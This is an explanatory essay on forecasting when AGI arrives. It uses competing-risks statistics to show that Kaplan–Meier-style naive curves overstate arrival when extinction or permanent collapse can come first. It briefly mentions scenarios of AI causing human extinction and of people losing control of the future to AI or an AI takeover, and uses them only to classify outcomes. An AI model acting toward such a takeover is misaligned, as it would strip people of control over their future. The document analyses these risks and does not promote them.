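# Cumulative incidence and naive survival curves in forecasts of when AGI arrives

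## What an arrival forecast measures when other events can come first

A forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive attaches a probability to a date, such as 10% by 2030 or 50% by 2045. AGI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters set that threshold differently, which is partly why their dates differ. Whatever the definition, the forecaster has to estimate the chance that AGI comes into existence by a given year, allowing for the possibility that human extinction or a lasting collapse of civilisation comes first.

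If everyone dies in 2040 before anyone has built AGI, AGI never arrives. A forecaster who treats that future as if observation had stopped in 2040 and AGI could still arrive later will overstate the probability of arrival. Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem, since a patient who dies of a heart attack cannot go on to develop cancer. In survival analysis, the study of the time until an event happens, statisticians use the term "competing risks" for cases in which one event can rule out another.

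### Arrival, prevention and the end of observation

Arrival is the first date on which AGI exists under the forecast's definition. If a forecast defines AGI as software that can do any desk job as well as a typical professional, and a laboratory first runs such software in March 2034, arrival is March 2034, even if the public hears of it a year later.

A preventing event is one that makes AGI's arrival permanently impossible if it happens first. The clearest example is a pandemic that kills every human in 2031, before AGI exists. Statisticians call this a competing event, though some use the term more loosely. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) also includes events that only change the odds of the outcome, such as surgery to remove the ovaries, which makes ovarian cancer much less likely. The strict sense is safer for forecasting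 arrival, because AGI can still arrive after an event that only delays it or makes it less likely.

Censoring happens when observation ends while arrival is still possible, so the outcome is unknown. For example, a simulated history is censored if it stops in 2060 with civilisation intact and no AGI. A forecast's horizon is the last date it covers, so a forecast that gives a probability for every year up to 2100 has a horizon of 2100.

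Two patient records illustrate why prevention and censoring need separate names. Satagopan and colleagues analysed records of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that raises the risk of blood cancer. One patient was alive without blood cancer at the last follow-up, 509 months after birth, and another died without it at 522 months. The first might still have developed blood cancer, but the second could not. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool for drawing survival curves, treats both as censored when blood cancer is the event of interest. A future in which humanity dies out in 2050 without AGI resembles the second patient, because we already know that AGI never arrives in it.

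### One world and many possible futures

Medical researchers can count patients, but a forecaster has only one world, in which AGI will either arrive or not. The methods still apply if the forecaster treats a probability as a share of imagined futures. The forecaster can imagine 1,000 possible futures, all consistent with what they know today, with more plausible kinds of future appearing more often. Each future runs until AGI arrives, a preventing event happens or the forecast horizon is reached. A 30% probability of arrival by 2040 then means that in 300 of the 1,000 futures, AGI arrives by 2040 and no preventing event comes before it.

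These futures differ partly through luck, such as whether a particular crisis turns into a war, and partly because the forecaster doesn't know something that is already settled, such as whether present methods of building AI are sufficient for AGI. The share of futures in which AGI arrives by a certain date mixes luck and ignorance, which does no harm when the question is only how probable arrival is by that date. But imagining the futures adds no evidence, because the forecaster gets the shares from judgement, or from a simulation that rests on judgement, rather than by counting cases as a hospital does.

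In 1760, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli set out to calculate how many people smallpox killed, using an imagined population of 1,300 newborns. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints his tables in English with a modern introduction. Bernoulli started from the astronomer Edmond Halley's mortality table for the city of Breslau, which began with 1,000 one-year-olds, and chose 1,300 as a reasonable number of births to have produced them. He then assumed that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who have not yet had it, and kills one in eight of those it infects.

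He wanted to make the case for inoculation, which meant deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox, at a small risk of killing them. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert replied within months, and Gosztonyi (2021), in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*, sets out his objections. D'Alembert doubted that the risks were the same at every age, and thought it unreasonable to build a model without data on this. He also argued that a father deciding whether to inoculate his son would find little comfort in a population average if the boy died.

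Both complaints apply to AGI forecasts, but the first is more serious. The shares can be no more reliable than the assumed rates behind them, and those rates are much harder to check for AGI than Bernoulli's were. The father's dilemma is about how to act on a probability, and is not a reason to think that the probability of a single event is meaningless.

### Three outcomes that sum to one

At any date t, each of the 1,000 futures falls into exactly one of three groups. Either AGI has arrived with no preventing event before it, or a preventing event came first, or neither has happened yet. The three shares therefore add up to one:

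F(t) + G(t) + S(t) = 1

F(t), the cumulative incidence function for arrival, is the probability that AGI arrives by t with no preventing event before it. G(t) is the same quantity for preventing events. S(t), the event-free probability, is the probability that neither AGI nor a preventing event has happened by t. If 510 of the 1,000 futures reach the end of 2040 with neither, S is 0.51 at that date. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) gives the general version of the rule, for any number of kinds of event.

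This holds at every age in Bernoulli's cohort. The last column below is 1,300 minus the other two columns. His yearly figures for other diseases add up to the same totals, to within one child.

| Age | Alive | Dead of smallpox | Dead of other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 732 | 54.5 | 513.5 |
| 10 | 661 | 77.7 | 561.3 |
| 24 | 572 | 98.3 | 629.7 |

By age 24, 44.0% of the children are alive, 7.6% have died of smallpox and 48.4% have died of other causes. In a forecast, death from smallpox would correspond to AGI's arrival and death from other causes to events that prevent it.

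The rule also provides a quick check on a forecast. If someone gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, extinction or collapse a 20% chance of coming first, and neither a 10% chance, the probabilities add up to 105%, so at least one is too high. The rule also shows what the remaining probability covers when a forecaster states only F. Satagopan and colleagues point out that one minus the cumulative incidence includes people who have already had the competing event, so it is not the probability of avoiding every event. Similarly, if a forecast gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2060, the remaining 40% includes futures in which AGI could still arrive later and futures in which it no longer can.

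### The cumulative incidence function and the naive curve

Calculating F(t) requires a hazard, the rate at which an event happens among futures in which neither AGI nor a preventing event has occurred yet. If 1,000 futures are still event-free at the start of 2035 and AGI arrives in 40 of them during the year, the arrival hazard for 2035 is about 4% a year. Preventing events have their own hazard. Statisticians call each of these a cause-specific hazard because it counts only one kind of event.

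Write λ(u) for the arrival hazard at time u, counting time from the date of the forecast. The cumulative incidence function is

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λ(u) du

The cumulative incidence of AGI by time t is the share of futures still event-free at each moment, multiplied by the rate at which AGI arrives among them, and summed over all moments up to t. Each preventing event lowers S(u), the event-free share, by removing a future in which AGI can no longer arrive.

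The naive curve leaves this out. With data on many histories, an analyst gets it by treating preventing events as censoring, running the Kaplan–Meier method for arrival and subtracting the result from one. With an assumed hazard, the same quantity is

N(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

The exponential term is the probability of reaching time t without AGI if its arrival were the only possible event. The formula does not include the hazard of events that would prevent AGI.

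In an invented example, the hazard of arrival is 4% a year and the hazard of preventing events is 1% a year, both constant. After 50 years, the probability that AGI has arrived (F) is 73.4%, the probability that a preventing event came first (G) is 18.4%, and the probability that neither has happened (S) is 8.2%. These add up to 100%. The naive curve for arrival (N), which ignores preventing events, is at 86.5%, and a naive curve for preventing events, which ignores arrival, is at 39.3%. These two figures and S add up to 134%, so the naive figures cannot both be shares of one population of futures. N is never below F, and the gap between them widens with time. If the rates never changed, F would level off at 80%, the probability that AGI ever arrives, while N would keep climbing towards 100%.

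The size of the gap depends on the case. On Bernoulli's assumptions, if smallpox were the only cause of death, nearly all children would have caught it by age 24, and 11.9% would have died of it. In his actual cohort the figure is 7.6%, because other diseases killed so many children early. Satagopan and colleagues found a large difference among the Fanconi patients, 199 of whom died without blood cancer. At 40 years after birth, the naive estimate of blood cancer incidence was 47.8%, while the cumulative incidence was 31.8%. In a second group, only 25 of 305 women with breast cancer died of other causes. The naive estimate of death from breast cancer within 15 years was 18.6%, close to the cumulative incidence of 17.6%.

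Espuny-Pujol describes the naive curve as a probability for a hypothetical setting in which competing events do not occur. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) also warns that treating competing events as censoring means pretending that they do not operate in the population under study. For AGI, the hypothetical setting is a world with no extinction and no lasting collapse. A forecaster may have good reasons to ask about such a world, but that is a different question from whether AGI will arrive in the actual one.

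Even the hypothetical reading assumes that the futures cut short by a preventing event would otherwise have had the same prospects of AGI as the futures that continued. Nobody can test this directly. Similarly, Columbia Public Health's *Competing Risk Analysis* notes that no one can find out whether a patient who died of a heart attack would later have died of breast cancer. The assumption may be wrong for AGI, since a world of hurried technological rivalry might be closer to both AGI and catastrophe. The cumulative incidence function F does not depend on this assumption, because F counts only what happens first in each future.

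If every future runs to its first event or to the horizon, a forecaster can get F by counting. F is harder to estimate when some histories are censored, meaning their records stop early. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2019), the plan for a study of side effects in clinical trials, describes the options. The Aalen–Johansen estimator accounts for both censoring and competing events, while a plain proportion accounts only for competing events and one minus Kaplan–Meier only for censoring.

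### Origins of the methods

Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, traces the first approach to competing risks to John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's weekly death records to compare the risks of dying from various diseases. Daniel Bernoulli's memoir followed in 1760, but others read it to the Paris Academy for him and the full text appeared only in 1766, according to Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002) in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*. In 1958 Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, showed how to estimate a survival curve when some records stop early. Edward Kaplan had been studying the lifetimes of vacuum tubes and Paul Meier had been studying cancer, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. Their method usually assumes that the time of the event is independent of the time at which a record stops, and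 they warned that in practice this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". The mathematics for several kinds of event came two decades later. Aalen, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis*, start their account of it with Odd Aalen's 1975 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. In 1978 Aalen and Søren Johansen published the estimator named after them.

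## Sorting outcomes into arrival, prevention, delay and missing information

To count first events, a forecaster has to decide what happened first in each imagined future. Most futures are easy to sort, but wars, bans and disasters caused by AI often end up in the wrong group. Three questions settle nearly all of them, if the forecaster asks them in this order:

1. Has AGI, as the forecast defines it, already existed? If so, the future counts as an arrival on the first date when it did, and nothing that happens later changes that.
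2. If not, can it still come to exist? If some event has ruled it out for good, the future counts as prevention, dated to that event.
3. If it still can, does the record continue? If the record stops, the future is censored. If it continues, the future is still event-free, however slowly AI is progressing.

A delayed future stays in the event-free share, S(t), until AGI arrives, something prevents it or the record stops, so delay is not a separate outcome.

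The order of the questions matters because a pandemic that kills everyone also ends all observation, so a forecaster who asked the third question before the second would record extinction as missing information. The second question includes the words "for good" because the wider definition of a competing risk, which Donoghoe and Gebski (2017) use in *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard*, could take in almost any war, recession or export ban when applied to AGI.

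### Eight cases

| Case | Group | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone in 2045, before AGI exists | Prevention | Preventing event in 2045 |
| A nuclear war in 2040 halts AI research for 20 years, then research resumes | Delay | Event-free, with a lower arrival hazard until recovery |
| Civilisation collapses in 2050 and never recovers | Prevention | Preventing event in 2050 |
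| Governments ban AGI research in 2035 but may lift the ban | Delay | Event-free, with a lower arrival hazard while the ban holds |
| A forecast question closes in 2100 with civilisation intact and no AGI | Missing information | Censored in 2100 |
| A simulation stops in 2060, short of its 2100 horizon, with neither event | Missing information | Censored in 2060 |
| AGI appears in 2048 and kills everyone in 2050 | Arrival | Arrival in 2048 |
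| AI that falls short of AGI causes human extinction in 2044 | Prevention | Preventing event in 2044 |

A forecaster can't tell in advance whether a collapse would be permanent, and neither could the people living through it, so the forecaster splits futures with a collapse between prevention and delay. If three in ten collapses would be permanent, 30 of every 100 such futures go under prevention and 70 under delay. AGI never arrives in a future with a permanent collapse, so F(t) is the same whether the forecaster dates prevention to the collapse itself or to the death of the last survivors centuries later.

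Events other than death can also prevent an outcome. Reeve and Held (2025), in *Competing Risks Survival Analysis*, give the example of patients who leave hospital healthy and so can no longer catch an infection there. The nearest equivalent for AGI would be a ban that nobody could ever evade or reverse. Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), notes that some people have called for a pause in AI development and others for a permanent halt. But even a halt meant to be permanent is only a delay if a later government could repeal it or a secret laboratory could evade it.

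Only one of the two cases of missing information affects a forecast of whether AGI arrives by 2100. If a question closes in 2100 and AGI has not arrived, the forecaster lacks only the date of any later arrival. But if a simulation stops in 2060 before AGI arrives, the forecaster doesn't know whether it would have arrived by 2100.

Forecasters may disagree about which events count as preventing AGI, but they can check how much the choice matters. The SAVVY researchers, who studied side effects in clinical trials, counted death as a competing event, along with others such as a patient stopping treatment when that ended the recording of side effects. They then repeated the analysis with death as the only competing event. A forecaster could likewise calculate F(t) with both extinction and permanent collapse as preventing events, then with extinction alone.

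### Catastrophes caused by AI

Extinction caused by AGI does not compete with arrival, because AGI must arrive before it can kill everyone. Extinction prevents any later arrival of AGI, but it can still happen after AGI arrives. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this "semi-competing risks" and gives the example of serious infection and death after cancer treatment, where death prevents a later infection but an infected patient can still die.

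Estimates of the total risk of extinction by 2100 usually include extinction caused by AGI, so a forecaster who uses the whole estimate as the chance of prevention makes G(t) too high and F(t) too low.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, which helps to divide up such a total. State risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, build up for as long as the world is exposed to them. Step risks come during or just after a particular transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. State risks that would cause extinction or permanent collapse belong in the preventing hazard for the period before AGI arrives, but the step risk from AGI itself does not. However, the paper also counts synthetic biology as a step risk, and an engineered pathogen could kill everyone before AGI exists, so outcomes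 should be sorted by which event comes first rather than by type of risk.

Extinction caused by AI weaker than AGI competes with arrival. A system might be unable to do most jobs and still help someone design a lethal pathogen. However, machines might outlast humans and keep improving until they met the definition of AGI. Forecasters can address this by specifying whether AGI that first appears after human extinction would count as arrival.

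### How the definition of AGI changes the order of events

Suppose that in 2034 a laboratory runs software that can do any desk job as well as a typical professional but costs $10,000 an hour. In 2037 a rival state, afraid of being left behind, starts a war that ends in human extinction. If the forecast defines AGI by what software can do, AGI arrived in 2034. If the forecast also requires AGI to be as cheap as human labour, the war prevented it in 2037. The same future therefore counts towards F under the first definition and towards G under the second.

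Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use the more demanding kind of definition. Their "transformative AGI" must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and companies must already be using it at scale. They expect expensive AGI to come earlier, and argue that it could provoke a country such as Russia or China to attack. Partly for that reason, they put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%. Some of those wars would come after the first AGI at any price, so a forecaster of that earlier event can't use the 40% figure without adjusting it.

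Definitions based on economic growth can put arrival later still. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo discusses one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which requires software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. He argues that people could lose control of the future to AI years before growth picks up. Speeding up the whole economy may require cheap AI, new products and new factories, while a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to put a political faction in power. He says these arguments are not conclusive and growth could come first.

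Loss of control does not by itself prevent arrival. In two scenarios that Kokotajlo describes in detail, the economy speeds up after people have lost control, so AI could still reach Cotra's threshold. A takeover prevents arrival only if it leaves no human or machine able to bring about that growth. Kokotajlo's list also includes people using AI tools to cause an existential catastrophe before growth accelerates, which would count as prevention if it permanently ended AI development.

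The interval between capability and widespread use could also be long enough to affect how an outcome is classified. According to *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If so, a definition of AGI that requires widespread use would count a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI as happening before AGI.

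Whether a pause counts as a delay also depends on the definition of arrival. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That pause postpones arrival if it is defined by deployment, but not if it is defined by capability.

A threshold may even be unreachable from the start. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model in which AI approaches full automation of AI research and development but, by assumption, never reaches it. A forecaster who defined AGI as 100% automation of that work would get no arrival from the model at any date, even though nothing had prevented it. Such futures stay event-free, with an arrival hazard of zero. In the AI Futures Model, which METR uses for comparison, the automation curve for coding levels off above 100%, so AI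 does eventually automate all coding.

### Delays belong in the arrival hazard

Statisticians can picture competing risks as a diagram with one starting state and several end states. *Multiple imputation for cause-specific Cox models* describes the end states as "absorbing", meaning that nobody leaves them. A war followed by recovery does not belong among the preventing events because, unlike extinction, it is not absorbing.

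The simplest way to include a setback is to lower the arrival hazard while the setback lasts. Suppose 1,000 futures are event-free at the start of a year. In 100 of them the world is recovering from a war and has no chance of building AGI, and in the other 900 the arrival hazard is 4%. About 36 futures will reach AGI that year, so the hazard across all 1,000 is 3.6%.

An analyst could also temporarily leave the recovering futures out of the count. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that patients belong to the risk set only while the event can happen to them, and that they may leave the set and return. The hazard is then 36 out of 900, or 4%. This is correct as long as the analyst applies the 4% only to those 900 futures. Applying it to all 1,000 would give 40 arrivals, four too many.

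The forecaster can instead add a state to the diagram. *Simulation shows undesirable results for competing risks analysis with time-dependent covariates* uses this kind of model for hospital patients, who may catch pneumonia before they either die or go home. For AGI, the extra state would be "recovering from a war", with routes back to normal progress, to arrival and to prevention. It is worth adding if the recovery years have their own dangers, such as a higher chance of a second and final war. But the forecaster then needs a rate for every route, and if there is little evidence for those rates, as is often the case, a lower average hazard is the more honest choice.

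A delay can reduce the chance that AGI ever arrives, because it gives preventing events more time to occur. Take 100 futures that are event-free in 2040, with the invented hazards used earlier: 4% a year for arrival and 1% for prevention. With no war, AGI arrives in 76 of them by 2100. If a war stops all progress until 2060, while the prevention hazard stays at 1%, and the arrival hazard then returns to 4%, AGI arrives in 57 by 2100, which is 19 fewer. Some of those 19 would get AGI after 2100, but in others a preventing event has come first.

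Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that each of five things will derail transformative AGI: regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. They put the chance that war derails it at 30% for a 2043 deadline, but 10% for a 2100 deadline. Combining their figures for all five gives a 62% chance of derailment by 2043 and 28% by 2100. The comparison is rough, because each figure assumes that the technical steps have gone well enough to meet the deadline. Even so, the chance that something has permanently prevented AGI cannot fall as the horizon gets longer, so most of the derailments by 2043 must be delays. Some of the 28% may be delays too, since they include a lasting lack of interest in building AGI, which a later generation could reverse.

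### Two common sorting errors

Counting a delay as prevention makes the probability of arrival too low. In the example of the 2040 war, a forecaster who counted the war as prevention would record no arrivals by 2100 in those 100 futures, when the correct number is 57. The error has no effect if the forecast stops in 2055, because AGI could not have arrived in those futures by then. It matters only when the forecast extends past the recovery, so it is easy to miss when someone turns a short forecast into a long one.

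Counting prevention as censoring makes the probability of arrival too high, as in the naive curve. This mistake is easy to make because the standard Kaplan–Meier method treats different cases alike. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* explains that it censors a patient whether researchers lost contact, the study ended or something else made the event impossible.

The two errors have opposite effects on the estimate, but they do not cancel out. A forecaster who labels the 2040 war as prevention and then censors every preventing event in effect assumes that neither the war nor extinction ever happens. The calculation then gives 91 arrivals per 100 futures by 2100 instead of 57.

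## Why treating extinction as censoring overstates arrival

How much the naive curve overstates the probability of AGI depends on how often events such as extinction prevent AGI, and on when those events happen. Suppose that in 40 of 100 possible futures, humanity dies out before 2050 without having built AGI. AGI arrives between 2050 and 2100 in 30 of the remaining 60, and neither event happens by 2100 in the other 30. The cumulative incidence of AGI by 2100 is then 30%.

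The naive curve gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier method starts with a survival figure of 100%. Each time AGI arrives in a future, the method multiplies this figure by the share of futures under observation that got past that moment without AGI. An extinction only reduces the number of futures under observation, so in 2050 the figure is still 100%, with 60 futures left. The first arrival multiplies it by 59/60, the second by 58/59 and the thirtieth by 30/31. The terms in between cancel, which leaves 30/60, and one minus that is 50%.

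Now suppose the arrivals come first. AGI arrives in 30 of the 100 futures before 2050, and humanity dies out without AGI in 40 of the other 70 after that. The first arrival multiplies the survival figure by 99/100, the second by 98/99, and so on to 70/71 for the thirtieth. This leaves 70%, so the naive curve gives the correct 30%. Espuny-Pujol, who adapts the example from earlier work, uses the same numbers for two imaginary groups of patients, with relapse in place of AGI and death without relapse in place of extinction. The true risks are the same in both groups, but the naive estimate of relapse is 20 percentage points too high in the group where the deaths come first and exact in the other.

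### How censoring credits arrivals to lost futures

Gooley, Leisenring and colleagues explain the error in *Estimation of Failure Probabilities in the Presence of Competing Risks* (1999) by tracking how much each patient can add to the estimate. In the AGI example, each of the 100 futures starts with one percentage point and adds it to the estimate if AGI arrives. When the Kaplan–Meier method censors a future, it divides that future's point equally among the futures still running. Statisticians call this redistribution to the right, because the points move to later dates on the time axis.

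In the first example, 40 futures end before AGI arrives, and the method divides their 40 points equally among the remaining 60. Each of those 60 then counts for 1.67 points instead of one. AGI arrives in 30 of them, so arrival gets 50 points instead of 30.

This sharing makes sense when the outcome is unknown. Suppose the 40 futures were simulations that stopped in 2050 because the computer ran out of time, with civilisation still intact. Half of the 60 longer simulations reached AGI, so the best guess is that 20 of the 40 would have reached it too. Adding these 20 to the 30 observed arrivals gives 50, and the Kaplan–Meier answer is right. But if humanity is extinct in those 40 futures, they have no chance of reaching AGI, so the extra 20 arrivals never happen.

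The error grows with the hazard of preventing events. Suppose the arrival hazard is a constant 25% a year, and compare three constant hazards of preventing events, all of them invented:

| Prevention hazard per year | Naive estimate at two years | Cumulative incidence at two years | Preventing event came first by two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| 10% | 39% | 36% | 14% |
| 99% | 39% | 18% | 73% |

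The naive estimate stays at 39% even when other events prevent AGI in most futures. The arrival hazard is correct in all three rows, but the naive curve converts it into a probability as if AGI could still arrive in every future for the full two years.

Anyone judging an AGI forecast can ask the forecaster to raise the yearly risk of extinction to an unrealistic level, such as 50%, and rerun the calculation with the same arrival hazard. If the probability of AGI by 2100 doesn't fall, the forecast is a naive curve.

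### Proof that the naive curve is never too low

To see why the naive curve can never understate the cumulative incidence of AGI, write λ(u) for the arrival hazard, as before, and μ(u) for the hazard of preventing events. Let Λ(u) and M(u) be the totals of these two hazards from the date of the forecast up to time u. The event-free probability is

S(u) = exp(−Λ(u) − M(u))

M(u) can't be negative, so S(u) is never larger than exp(−Λ(u)), the share of futures that would be left if only arrivals removed them. Both curves add up the same arrival hazard over time, but they apply it to different shares:

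F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λ(u) du

N(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−Λ(u)) λ(u) du

The second line is the earlier formula for the naive curve, 1 − exp(−Λ(t)), written as a running total. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the excess:

N(t) − F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ [exp(−Λ(u)) − S(u)] λ(u) du

Neither the bracket nor the hazard can be negative, so each moment adds zero or a positive amount to the excess. The excess therefore can't be negative or shrink over time. A naive forecast that is five percentage points too high for 2050 is at least five points too high for 2100, however safe the decades between are. The excess is zero only if no preventing event can happen before the last date on which AGI could arrive.

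Espuny-Pujol proves the same result for estimates from data. Each observed arrival raises each estimate by its survival share divided by the number of histories still at risk. The share for the cumulative incidence falls with every arrival or extinction, while the share for the naive estimate falls only with arrivals. The naive estimate therefore rises by at least as much at each arrival.

The proof doesn't require the two hazards to be unrelated. If they rise together, the naive curve is still at or above F.

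### An upper limit on the error

A forecaster who has only a naive figure can still work out how wrong it could be. We can model each future with two independent clocks, one for AGI and one for prevention, each ringing at a random time with the same hazard as its event. The first clock to ring determines which event happens. F(t) is then the share of futures in which the AGI clock has rung first by time t, and G(t) is the share in which the prevention clock has.

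The naive curve N(t) is the probability that the AGI clock rings by t, whether or not the prevention clock has already rung. It therefore counts all the futures in F(t), plus any in which the prevention clock rings first and the AGI clock rings later but still before t. These additional futures are the excess. A preventing event came first in every one of them, so their share can't be larger than G(t):

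N(t) − F(t) ≤ G(t)

The same upper bound follows from algebra, without the clocks. S(t) is at most exp(−Λ(t)), so N(t) is at most 1 − S(t), which equals F(t) + G(t).

In the earlier example with hazards of 4% a year for arrival and 1% for prevention, a preventing event comes first within 50 years in 18.4% of futures. The naive curve overstates arrival by about 13 points, because AGI would have arrived by year 50 in 71% of those futures if nothing had prevented it. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) prove in *Competing Risks* that this excess, as a fraction of the naive figure, equals the probability that a competing event came first, given that the event of interest would have happened by time t without competing events. Here, 15% of the futures that the naive curve counts as arrivals by year 50 are ones in which AGI can no longer arrive.

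Espuny-Pujol's work leads to a tighter limit. He proves that, for given numbers of each event, the naive estimate is highest when every preventing event happens before the first arrival, as in the first set of 100 futures. If every history runs to its first event or the horizon, the naive estimate is then the number of arrivals divided by the number of histories without a preventing event. The naive curve can't exceed this ratio:

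N(t) ≤ F(t) / (1 − G(t))

The same limit holds for a curve calculated from hazards, because S(u) is never smaller than it would be if all the preventing events by time t had happened at the start. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest value that F can take:

F(t) ≥ N(t) × (1 − G(t))

Suppose a naive forecast gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2060, and the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a preventing event comes first by then. The correct probability is between 57% and 60%. The simpler limit would have put the lower end at 55%. A forecaster who has only a naive figure for preventing events can use it in place of G(t). That figure is never below the true value, so the lower limit is still valid, though looser.

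The independent clocks are only a device for calculation. In reality, the futures that end in extinction may be ones in which AGI was unusually close or unusually distant. *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions* (Peterson, 1976) shows what the observed first events imply about each clock when the clocks may be linked. The result, as restated in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997), is that the probability of one clock ringing by t lies between F(t) and F(t) + G(t).

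For the 100 futures, the probability that the AGI clock rings by 2100 ranges from 30%, if none of the 40 worlds lost to extinction would have built AGI by then, to 70%, if all of them would have. When the extinctions come first, the naive curve gives 50% because it assumes, untestably, that the lost worlds had the same prospects as the others. Bedford and Meilijson describe one further restriction, which they credit to Crowder: the gap between the clock's probability and F can't shrink over time. The tighter limit of F(t)/(1 − G(t)) applies only to the naive curve, and the clock's probability can exceed it if the AGI and extinction clocks are linked.

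### Why the order of events matters

In some futures both clocks ring by t. The naive curves for arrival and for preventing events both count these futures, although only one event can come first in each. Because the clocks are independent, the share of futures counted twice is the product of the two naive figures. In the example with hazards of 4% and 1%, it is 86.5% times 39.3%, or 34%, which is why the two naive figures and the event-free share added up to 134%.

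The false count is on the naive curve for whichever event, AGI or prevention, came later. If all 40 extinctions precede the 30 arrivals, the naive arrival curve is 20 points too high and the extinction curve is correct at 40%. If all the arrivals come first, the arrival curve is correct and the extinction curve gives 57% instead of 40%. Espuny-Pujol calls the combined excess of the naive curves the Total Overestimation Diagnostic, and proves that it is above zero at the end of follow-up whenever at least two kinds of event have occurred, so a forecaster who publishes naive curves for both AGI and extinction will get at least one of them wrong.

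His proof of the worst order works by swapping neighbouring events. Suppose 100 futures are running when AGI arrives in one, and a preventing event then ends another. The arrival multiplies the survival figure by 99/100. If the preventing event comes first, only 99 futures are running when AGI arrives, and the multiplier falls to 98/99. Each such swap therefore raises the final naive estimate of arrival, and repeated swaps put all the preventing events first.

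To describe the order of events in a dataset, Espuny-Pujol pairs each event of interest with each competing event and takes the share of pairs in which the competing event came first. He calls this the Order Index. Four possible orders for the same 30 arrivals and 40 preventing events show how much it captures:

| Order of events among 100 futures | Order Index | Naive estimate of arrival | Excess over the true 30% |
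|---|---|---|---|
| 40 preventing events, then 30 arrivals | 1 | 50.0% | 20.0 points |
| 15 arrivals, 40 preventing events, 15 arrivals | 0.5 | 43.3% | 13.3 points |
| 20 preventing events, 30 arrivals, 20 preventing events | 0.5 | 37.5% | 7.5 points |
| 30 arrivals, then 40 preventing events | 0 | 30.0% | 0 points |

The two middle rows have the same Order Index but quite different errors, so the index is only a rough guide. Espuny-Pujol used 80,000 simulated datasets to derive a rule of thumb that predicts the excess for one event from the combined excess and the Order Index. The rule was off by 0.7 points on average across six medical datasets, which is a small test. For the two middle rows it predicts 10.7 and 10.2 points, and is off by almost three points each time. A forecaster who has the hazards can calculate the excess directly instead of using the rule.

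For AGI, the size of the error depends on whether the dangers are greatest before or after AGI is likely to arrive. If the risk of a final war is concentrated in the next 15 years and AGI is unlikely before 2050, most of the events that could prevent AGI would come before most of its possible arrival dates, and the error is close to its upper limit. If AGI is likely within 15 years and the same total risk is spread over a century, much of the risk comes too late to affect whether AGI arrives, and the error is small.

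Genuine censoring has little effect on the average error. Espuny-Pujol simulated five censoring patterns, from complete follow-up to heavy random censoring. The combined excess at five years averaged 20.7 points with no censoring and 20.9 points with the heaviest censoring, though the estimates varied about 4.5 times as much with the heaviest. If some of a forecaster's simulations stop early for unrelated reasons, the estimates become noisier, but the naive curve would overstate arrival by about as much if every simulation ran to the end.

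### Two kinds of evidence from patients

The naive estimate can be much too high when competing events are common. Espuny-Pujol analysed 241 patients with a blood abnormality that can turn into myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, or a related malignancy. After 25 years, 58 patients had developed cancer, 145 had died without it and 38 had experienced neither. The true share with cancer was 24.1%, while the naive estimate was 38.6%.

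The true share and the 60.2% who had died first are alone enough to show that the naive estimate could be at most about 60%. The actual estimate was well below that limit because the cancers and deaths were thoroughly mixed in time, with an Order Index of 0.50.

A competing event's share of all events poorly predicts the size of the error. Among 646 leukaemia patients, competing events made up 40.2% of events, and the naive estimate was 7.7 points too high. Among 170 patients with a liver disease, they made up 38.9%, but the naive estimate was only 0.4 points too high. Event order does not explain the difference, since the Order Index was 0.60 in both groups.

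The groups differed mainly in their total number of events. By the end of follow-up, only 18 of the liver patients had experienced either event, and seven of those events were competing. Among the leukaemia patients, 376 had experienced an event, of which about 151 were competing. With so few competing events in the liver group, the naive estimate could be only slightly wrong. A forecaster should therefore look at the absolute chance that a preventing event comes first by the horizon, rather than how that chance compares with the chance of AGI. If extinction is half as likely as AGI over the next five years but both are very unlikely, the naive curve will be nearly right for that period.

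### The size of the error in medicine and lending

In pooled medical studies, the naive estimate is typically between a fifth and two-fifths too high. *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2018) combined 55 studies that had used both methods. The naive estimate was on average 1.41 times the cumulative incidence, and 2.36 times where competing events were frequent relative to the event of interest. These averages may be higher than in medicine as a whole, because researchers have more reason to report both figures when they expect them to differ.

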